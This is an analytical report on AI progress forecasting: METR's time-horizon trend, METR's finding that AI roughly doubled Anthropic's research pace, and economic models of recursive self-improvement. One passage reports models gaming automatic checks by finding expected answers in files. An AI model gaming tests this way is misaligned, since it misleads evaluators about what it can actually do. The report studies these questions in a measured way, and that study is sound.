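Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand; Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) attributes the finding to the news site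 The Information.

Longer tasks are also harder to time. If three experts each spend a week on a 40-hour task, METR pays for 120 hours of skilled work and gets one data point. For a task lasting a work-year, it would pay for 6,000 hours. METR therefore has to estimate the length of its longest tasks, so it has the least direct measurement for the part of the scale that matters most for forecasting. METR's capacity is also limited. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results may come long after a model's release and that METR may skip some models.

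Some research work also has no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results did not surprise him. The results fit a common explanation of recent progress, which is that developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where success is quick to verify, and much less well for choosing a research direction.

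METR has tried a different measure for open-ended research, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget above which a human would achieve more improvement than an AI system for the same money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 of working time for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

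### Turning a trend into a date

If a horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time it needs to reach a target is:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

If the current horizon is 16 hours, the March 2026 figure for the Mythos preview, then reaching 2,000 hours, roughly one person's work-year, would take a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. The table shows how many years that would take at each of METR's three rates, and gives the same estimates for an easier and a harder target.

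| Target | Doublings | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 5.5 years |

If the projection starts in March 2026, a model would reach the work-year target in late 2027, in the autumn of 2028 or at the end of 2029. The November figures, with a 40-hour week as the starting point and a doubling every 3.6 months, give a similar date, the summer of 2028.

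These projections assume a steady rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons grew about tenfold a year after 2024, compared with about threefold before, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been using little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could raise that share very quickly, but they cannot keep doing so once it is large. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a similar argument and calculates that if the effect ended soon, horizons would be less than a year ahead of the older trend. If that is right, the 196-day column is the better guide to the later doublings. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

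Others expect growth to speed up. Todd reports that many people think a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months, so each doubling of task length should come more easily than the last. A reader of his article objected that being able to manage a task of several weeks does not make junior programmers able to guide a large project for years.

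### Which horizon would be enough?

Nobody knows what horizon a model would need before it could automate AI research. A work-year is a convenient round number, and no experiment has shown that a model that reached it could replace a research team. Full forecasts have to assume a threshold and combine it with other estimates.

Because horizons grow exponentially, even a large error in the threshold changes the date only modestly. A target ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, which take about ten months at the fastest rate and 21 months at the slowest. Two people who disagree about the threshold by a factor of ten can therefore both expect automated research before 2032.

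That reassurance holds only if some horizon is long enough for a model to automate research. A model might complete year-long programming projects with clear specifications and still be poor at deciding which projects are worth a year of work. METR's results on judgement make this a serious possibility. The formula would then correctly predict the horizon but not when research will be automated, because that would depend on progress in a skill that the horizon barely measures.

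### Reliability, sample size and cheating

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects to the 50% horizon on the grounds that an employer would not keep a programmer who failed half the time. He also points out that METR publishes no figures for 95% or 99% success. For Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of almost five hours, the curve gives a rough estimate of about two minutes for the 95% horizon. This estimate extrapolates to very short tasks, where one badly designed task could distort the result, but it shows how much the choice of threshold matters.

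The usual reply is that the date depends mostly on the growth rate. Nathan Witkin, who severely criticizes the chart in *Against the METR graph*, accepts that models have improved at a similar rate at 80% success. In the worked example, starting from the Mythos preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours adds about 2.4 doublings, which delays the work-year target by 7 to 15 months. A 50% success rate can also be useful when answers are easy to check, since a company can run several attempts and keep the one that works. Repeated attempts help much less when a failure does damage or goes unnoticed.

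Another weakness is the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for models in late 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's measured horizon. Most were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems, which developers were already training their models to do. METR has since expanded the suite, which now has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Random errors also matter less for a trend across many models than for any one model. Even the wide interval for Opus 4.6 spans only 3.7 doublings, or 11 months to two years of progress. Training aimed at the test is a more serious problem, because it can bias the whole trend. Todd still prefers this benchmark to any other, because it tests the coding and research skills that would help AI to improve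 AI.

Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. A model may pass an automatic check without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in a file. METR can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. Because there are so few long tasks, this choice can change the estimated time horizon a good deal. Counting the run as a failure seems right for measuring whether the model does useful work, but it can understate ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the problem properly.

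### Clean tasks and real work

METR has listed ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin bases much of his argument on these differences. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The models do not have to work with or compete against anyone, they rarely have to ration a scarce resource, and a mistake seldom ruins the attempt. Lee adds that in real workplaces people often have to work out what the task is, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

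The tasks also cover only software. Marcus notes that a 16-hour horizon does not show that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. This is a good objection to treating the chart as a measure of general intelligence, but it has less force against a forecast about automating AI research, much of which is software work.

Until recently nobody outside the companies could check how well the chart predicted performance on real research. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported AI agents' monthly success rates on its researchers' own tasks from January to July. The rates had generally risen, but more than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Google DeepMind then published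 a similar chart for a single period. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* extended the series to October with an updated method.

Naam compared these figures with the forecasters' curves. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizon he derives from ECI scores is 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The one in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either curve implied, so the gap was widening.

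The forecasters had anticipated part of this gap. Naam acknowledges that METR knew its task lengths reflect generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. He also says *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times and real ones could differ significantly. Its curve described software tasks of METR's kind, so a mismatch with OpenAI's office work does not show that the curve was wrong about those tasks. Part of the gap may also come from converting index scores into hours. Todd made a similar conversion in the spring, using Anthropic's version of the index, and predicted an 80% horizon of about 6 hours for the Mythos preview. METR measured about half that.

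OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check on the growth rate. From March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of METR's kind through those points puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the benchmark trend. But the same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it barely grew. The 80% figures are less certain because those task lengths are far below the range of the data. Still, they support Naam's view of reliable work, while the 50% figures suggest that the benchmark's growth rate carries over to real research better than he allows.

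A task's length also explains only part of how hard it is for AI. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

Naam's figures would greatly change the worked example. A 16-minute horizon at 80% success would have to double almost 13 times to reach a work-year. If each doubling took four months, it would get there in early 2031. At the pace the rough check suggests for OpenAI's 80% horizon, it would take about twenty years.

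## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Short timelines depend on AI speeding up the research that improves AI, and a time horizon does not measure that directly. A company could hand many tasks to its models and still improve them no faster if something else holds up the work. For most of 2026, outsiders had to judge the effect from company statements and experiments on individual programmers. On 5 November, METR published a finding based on Anthropic's internal data that the pace of AI research at the company had roughly doubled.

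### From a faster worker to faster progress

AI can speed up a researcher's work on a task, a company's research as a whole, or the improvement of the company's models. A large speedup for the researcher can lead to only a small one for the models, but people often quote a figure for one kind of speedup as if it applied to the others.

Suppose a research project takes ten days, six for writing code and four for running experiments on chips that are already fully booked. If an AI system makes the coding 12 times as fast, those six days become half a day. The project then takes 4.5 days, so the company finishes projects about 2.2 times as fast. Suppose also that half of the yearly improvement in the company's models used to come from research and half from training them with more computing power. Only the research half speeds up, so the models improve about 1.6 times as fast. These numbers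 are invented, but they show that a company can truthfully report a 12-fold speedup in coding while its models improve only about 1.6 times as fast.

The gain shrinks further if the extra projects are less valuable than the old ones. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. HotNews' *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of the work they did with its help would not otherwise have been done. Some of that work may have been very useful, but much of it was presumably a lower priority than what they were already doing, so counting all of it as time saved would overstate the benefit.

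AI could also help with the steps that faster coding doesn't speed up. If it chose experiments better than people do, for example, the company would waste less chip time. This is why research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, matters so much to forecasters.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

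Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used to train models, headcounts, staff surveys and data on the efficiency of its training methods. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but it did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and did not do so, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

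The main public measurement tracks progress on benchmarks using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the pace of progress. The later internal models make a lasting change more plausible.

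METR then tried to work out why progress had sped up. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so compute still contributes to progress but cannot explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and other changes about 0.2. In the example above, where half of progress comes from research, AI would have to make research about 2.4 times as productive to add that much.

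The 80% figure is a judgement, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI's help they now tried far more.

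The staff METR spoke to said most of this speed-up came from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR also looked for obstacles that could stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data, training compute or compute for experiments, or limits on better algorithms, and found no evidence of a significant one. But it had little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of these obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. If no obstacle appears, faster progress could lead to still faster progress, but the assessment does not show that it will.

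### How firm is the factor of two?

METR's headline figure is a judgement by most of the staff who worked on the project, and it applies to well-specified tasks. These staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The benchmark estimates also vary with the method.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7 |
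| METR's main analysis of AECI, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

Even the lower end of the 1.5 to 2.8 interval is a substantial acceleration, but Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how many benchmark tasks are easy and how many are hard. Because the index's units are arbitrary, changing that assumption can stretch or compress parts of the scale. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

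The date chosen for the change can matter even more. When Anthropic published its scores for the Mythos preview, it calculated the trend with the break at different models. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the old rate. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. The second figure rested on very few models after the break, so a single strong result could largely determine it. METR had several more models, and its estimate is closer to the lower figure.

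The lower result for all developers, 1.4, has at least two possible explanations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, 1.9 is too high. A simpler explanation is that other companies have not sped up as much, in which case 1.4 is weak evidence about Anthropic.

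METR also listed reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's concern that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Models did poorly in METR's own tests of open-ended research, which makes this concern serious.

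On the other hand, METR thought it might have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. AI could also take over more research tasks and speed up progress again. AI's real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index, so a doubling on the index could understate the change.

The redactions make all of this harder to judge. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, on which any forecast of further acceleration depends. METR could tell readers where a conclusion rested on redacted material, but it acknowledged that they would have to rely on its judgement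 far more than is ideal.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers who trust METR have good reason to believe that progress at Anthropic has sped up substantially, but for anyone else the main evidence is an index whose estimates range from almost no change to nearly a tripling.

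METR deserves some trust here because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration and so was not simply confirming a view it already held. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Anthropic's reply and its own threshold

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety commitments, replied the day METR published. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says many of METR's conclusions match his own. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but finds it hard to say by how much. He also points to METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

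McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping training methods from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping the evidence from governments, which could examine it in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the evidence.

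Anthropic had already said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

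METR separately reviewed that report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial reason to appear fast. But its public estimate was lower than METR's, so deliberate exaggeration is a poor explanation for METR's result.

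In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is meant to be reached before models become dangerous.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. Her statement was firmer than METR's formal finding about the July models, but it described the situation several months later. McCandlish did not say whether he agreed, but he promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, its position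 under the policy, and new safety and security measures.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR's autumn findings suggest that this possibility was real, since most of the speed-up they describe came from AI working as an assistant.

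### Why employees report much larger gains

In October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

Some people had already doubted Anthropic's earlier surveys. *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions a technical document in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. One contributor suspected that the figures were inflated, and another did not believe them. METR's May review criticized the survey in the February report more specifically, for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it.

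The best-known reason for doubting such estimates is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

That trial used tools from early 2025, so its main result is a poor guide to what AI can do now. METR's *February 2026 progress report* gives estimates from newer data. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers kept out of the experiment tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and those may have been the tasks where AI helped most.

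The 2025 result on people's beliefs is more relevant to the Slack polls. The programmers thought AI had cut their time to about 80% of what it would have been, when it had actually risen to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce Anthropic's 12 to 8, which is still four times METR's estimate for the company's progress. Either the employees overestimated far more than the programmers did, or most of their gain is lost before it reaches the finished model. The example at the start of this section shows how easily the gain could be lost.

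### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures that do not depend on how productive their staff feel. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an automation index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company put the share at less than 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the share would be too high if they overrated Claude's contribution.

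A share of the work also differs from a gain in speed. If the 26% refers to working time and people no longer had to spend any time on that part, they would need only about three-quarters of the time they needed before, which would make them roughly 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would therefore also require AI to speed up the work that people still lead. METR heard much the same from Anthropic's staff.

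Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The rise in the data has been very fast, but it covers only a few months. Companies are also likely to give AI the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the research may be much harder to automate than the first.

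OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The company's figures on how often its agents needed help, even with tasks of four to eight hours, suggest that the system needs a good deal of supervision. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a full AI researcher by March 2028.

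An outside test gave less encouraging results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors judged both results and rejected them. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two questions had a similar outcome.

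Two papers are too few to estimate how often AI research fails, and the authors may have been demanding judges of work that competed with their own. The agents also ran on older models than those behind METR's latest figures. But the result fits the other evidence well. An AI system that can do the engineering but cannot produce a result that experts accept would still save a research team a lot of time, if people still chose the questions and checked the answers. Anthropic could therefore be progressing twice as fast with AI that is still a poor researcher on its own.

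## Whether self-improvement would keep accelerating

AI that helps with AI research could start a loop in which each model helps to build a better one. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that was far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes explicit that this process has to repeat, which Good left implicit. Each system must build a successor that is better at AI research than itself.

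Repeated self-improvement would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, though. Each system could be a better researcher than the last and still take longer to build its successor, because earlier systems would already have found the easiest improvements. Economists have studied for decades whether research in other industries improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems, and several have recently applied their models to AI.

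### The growth model

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *S* be the level of a company's software, meaning how efficiently its algorithms turn computing power into ability. If *S* doubles, the company needs only half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let *R* be the company's research effort. Then:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−*β*) × *R*^*λ*

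The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much that speed rises when more research effort is applied at once. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. It is usually lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, constant effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If *β* is above 0, that percentage shrinks over time.

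Research effort then has to keep growing to hold the pace of progress steady, and each doubling of effort produces *r* = *λ*/*β* doublings of software.

In the past, research effort grew because companies hired people and bought chips. If AI did all the research, better software alone would increase the effort. A company that doubled its software's efficiency could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* would grow in step with *S*. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software supplies enough extra research to make the next one arrive sooner, while if *r* is below 1, the next one arrives later.

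The table shows how long each of five doublings would take, in months, if *β* is 1 and the first takes four months.

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | about 12 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 9.2 | about 32 |

If the pattern in the first row continued, the time per doubling would shrink so fast that software would become infinitely good after about 16 and a half months. That is impossible, so the model must break down at some point. The practical question is how much software would improve before then.

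Even in the last row, where the loop gradually slows, software efficiency could still double five times in under three years, a 32-fold increase. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that each doubling adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so five would add about 22. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores only 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025.

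The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, *r* is still 1.4, but the five doublings take about 15 months instead of 12.

### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, so past data can give an estimate. The same calculation works for computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If density doubled about every two years, it doubled more than 20 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which makes *r* roughly 5. Despite these diminishing returns, a chip industry in which denser chips did all the research would have accelerated. People often cite the paper as evidence against an intelligence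 explosion, but diminishing returns prevent one only if they are stronger than this.

The evidence is weaker for AI software. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the returns to research in several areas of software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the results as imperfect and mixed, with values above 1 possible. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more confident, concluding in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly.

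Cunningham and his eight co-authors, most of them economists, use an *r* of exactly 1, the boundary between the two outcomes. They take an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year and assume that research effort also triples, because the number of staff and chips has been growing at roughly that rate. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, each of which implies a different *r*.

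| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

These estimates are consistent with both outcomes. If research effort had only doubled each year, every value of *r* would be about 1.6 times as high. Better data would narrow the range, but companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024.

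Even a precise estimate of *r* could mislead. Companies added staff and chips together, so the historical *r* measures the return to increasing both, while a software loop would increase only the number and quality of researchers. Some new algorithms also help large models much more than small ones, as the first two rows of the table show. If their benefits appear only as training runs grow, some past software progress depended on buying more chips. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could then find excellent algorithms but gain little from them.

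### Chips as the limiting input

The compute objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before might produce ideas much faster than it could test them.

Whether this stops the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which measures how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, *σ* is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of chips to researchers. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute *K* and researchers *L* in a standard formula:

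research effort = (*γ* × *K*^*ρ* + (1−*γ*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ*−1)/*σ*

The weight *γ* (gamma) is the importance of chips relative to researchers. The table shows the factor by which research effort would increase if chips and researchers had equal weight and the number of researchers grew while the number of chips stayed the same.

| *σ* | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
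|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of people could have produced an explosion without AI. When *σ* is above 1, an explosion requires only that *r* exceed 1. When *σ* is exactly 1, the need for chips slows the loop without capping it, and *r* has to exceed 2 if researchers and chips are weighted equally.

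Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The simplest interpretation is that they were replacing labour with computing power, which gives a *σ* of 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

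Their second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, even though computing power became cheaper. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

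The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio does not matter if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed a lot over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

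People who expect an explosion reply that AI with good research taste would waste fewer experiments, design tests more carefully, and try ideas on small models first. The second estimate allows for small tests, but assumes that researchers never get better at predicting from them how a large model will behave. If AI could make reliable predictions from models a tenth of the size people need, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. That would be a large one-time gain, but AI would have to keep making such gains to remove the limit.

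Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), say that experts disagree wildly about whether an automated workforce would start an explosive loop of self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which companies randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

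### Unautomated tasks and training time

Chips are not the only possible ceiling. If AI can do most research tasks but not all of them, people have to do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research a company could do in that case with unlimited computing power:

maximum research capacity = *L* / (1−*α*)^(1/(1−*σ*))

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *α* (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* measures how well extra work on one research task makes up for too little on another. The formula applies when *σ* is below 1. Partial automation can then increase research only up to a limit, which rises steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks. If *σ* is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, the company can do at most 4 times as much research as its staff could alone. At 90% of tasks the limit is 100 times, and at 99% it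 is 10,000 times.

The time each round of self-improvement takes also limits how fast it can accelerate. Ord points out that economic models tend to ignore this time, and shows that growth can become infinite only if it falls rapidly towards zero. In the example with an *r* of 1.4, the fifth doubling takes 1.3 months. If every doubling required a new training run of at least a month, later doublings could hardly get any faster. Ord also describes growth that stays faster than exponential forever without becoming infinite. A few years of such growth could still change the world a great deal, so his result counts against the most extreme version of Good's claim more than against short timelines.

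### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the research. They ask whether it could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no staff or chips. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

*r* × (research effort gained per unit of AI ability) × (AI ability gained per unit of software efficiency) > 1

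They set *r* at 1 and take the third quantity from Epoch's data, which give the 4.5 points per doubling mentioned above. With these values, the loop sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points also doubles research effort, or adds about 15% for each point on the index. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

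There was almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, so the estimate is rough. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. By the time of the Mythos preview, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 gives about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by about half, but it would have to double research effort for self-improvement to keep accelerating.

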